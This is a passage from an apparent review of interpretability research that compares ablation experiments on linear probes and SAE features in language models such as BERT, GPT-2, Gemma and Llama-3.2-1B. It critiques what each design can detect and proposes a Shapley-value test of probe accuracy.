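| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |

For toxicity and sentiment, the traced features clearly affect the probe's score. Removing about 190 toxicity features cut the toxicity probe's score by 60%, while removing almost 350 features from the token graph hardly changed it, so the drop isn't just an effect of removing many features. The reasoning probe gives little evidence of how the model would detect reasoning, because its score was negative for every test prompt.

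Palit and colleagues conclude that separate circuits represent a concept and produce the output, but their selection of features overstates the separation. They ablated features that appear in one graph and not the other, which excludes features with a large estimated effect on both outcomes. These shared features make up nearly half of the toxicity graph, and for truthfulness, removing them lowered the score three times as much as removing those found only in the probe's graph. None of the four conditions ablates a random set of active features of the same size, which would show how often removing that many features changes the next token.

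They also predicted the probe's accuracy at each layer from the shape of that layer's graph, with a rank correlation of 0.91 in Gemma. This is not an intervention, and the correlation is probably optimistic because they held out single layers of a concept while keeping neighbouring layers in the training data. From the middle of the network onwards, the graphs of adjacent layers share about 90% of their features. When they held out a whole concept in Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation ranged from −0.74 to 0.48.

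### What each experiment could detect

The experiments differ in what they changed and which output they measured, which limits the conclusions that a positive or negative result can support.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | All linear information about one property | BERT's word predictions |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | One SAE feature at a time | GPT-2's preference between two words |
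| Vankadaru and colleagues | Selected neurons or one direction in a layer | Output and correctness of the answers |
| Palit and colleagues | Between 130 and 540 features at once | The probe's score and the next token |

Redundancy affects these designs differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated one feature at a time, a leave-one-out measure that can miss features carrying the same cue. Amnesic probing avoids this by removing every linear trace of the property together, so it can't divide credit among the parts. Palit and colleagues removed many features together, which could confirm that the set as a whole mattered, but their result would look the same if a quarter of the features produced the entire effect.

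The choice of output to measure matters just as much. Palit and colleagues could have found that their features do not affect the probe, and ablation did leave the score almost unchanged for the truthfulness probe in Llama-3.2-1B, which was only 55% accurate. Finding no effect on the next token is weaker evidence that the network does not use a concept, because they checked only that token, and information about toxicity at one token may affect what the model writes several words later.

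Of the four studies, only Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests Shapley values, and those values divide a probe's logit, not its accuracy. To test Shapley values for accuracy, a researcher could ablate random coalitions of heads and record both the probe's accuracy and the network's own accuracy on a task that should require the probed property. These runs would give each head one Shapley value for the probe's accuracy and one for the network's. Comparing the two would show which heads contribute to the probe's accuracy but not to the network's.
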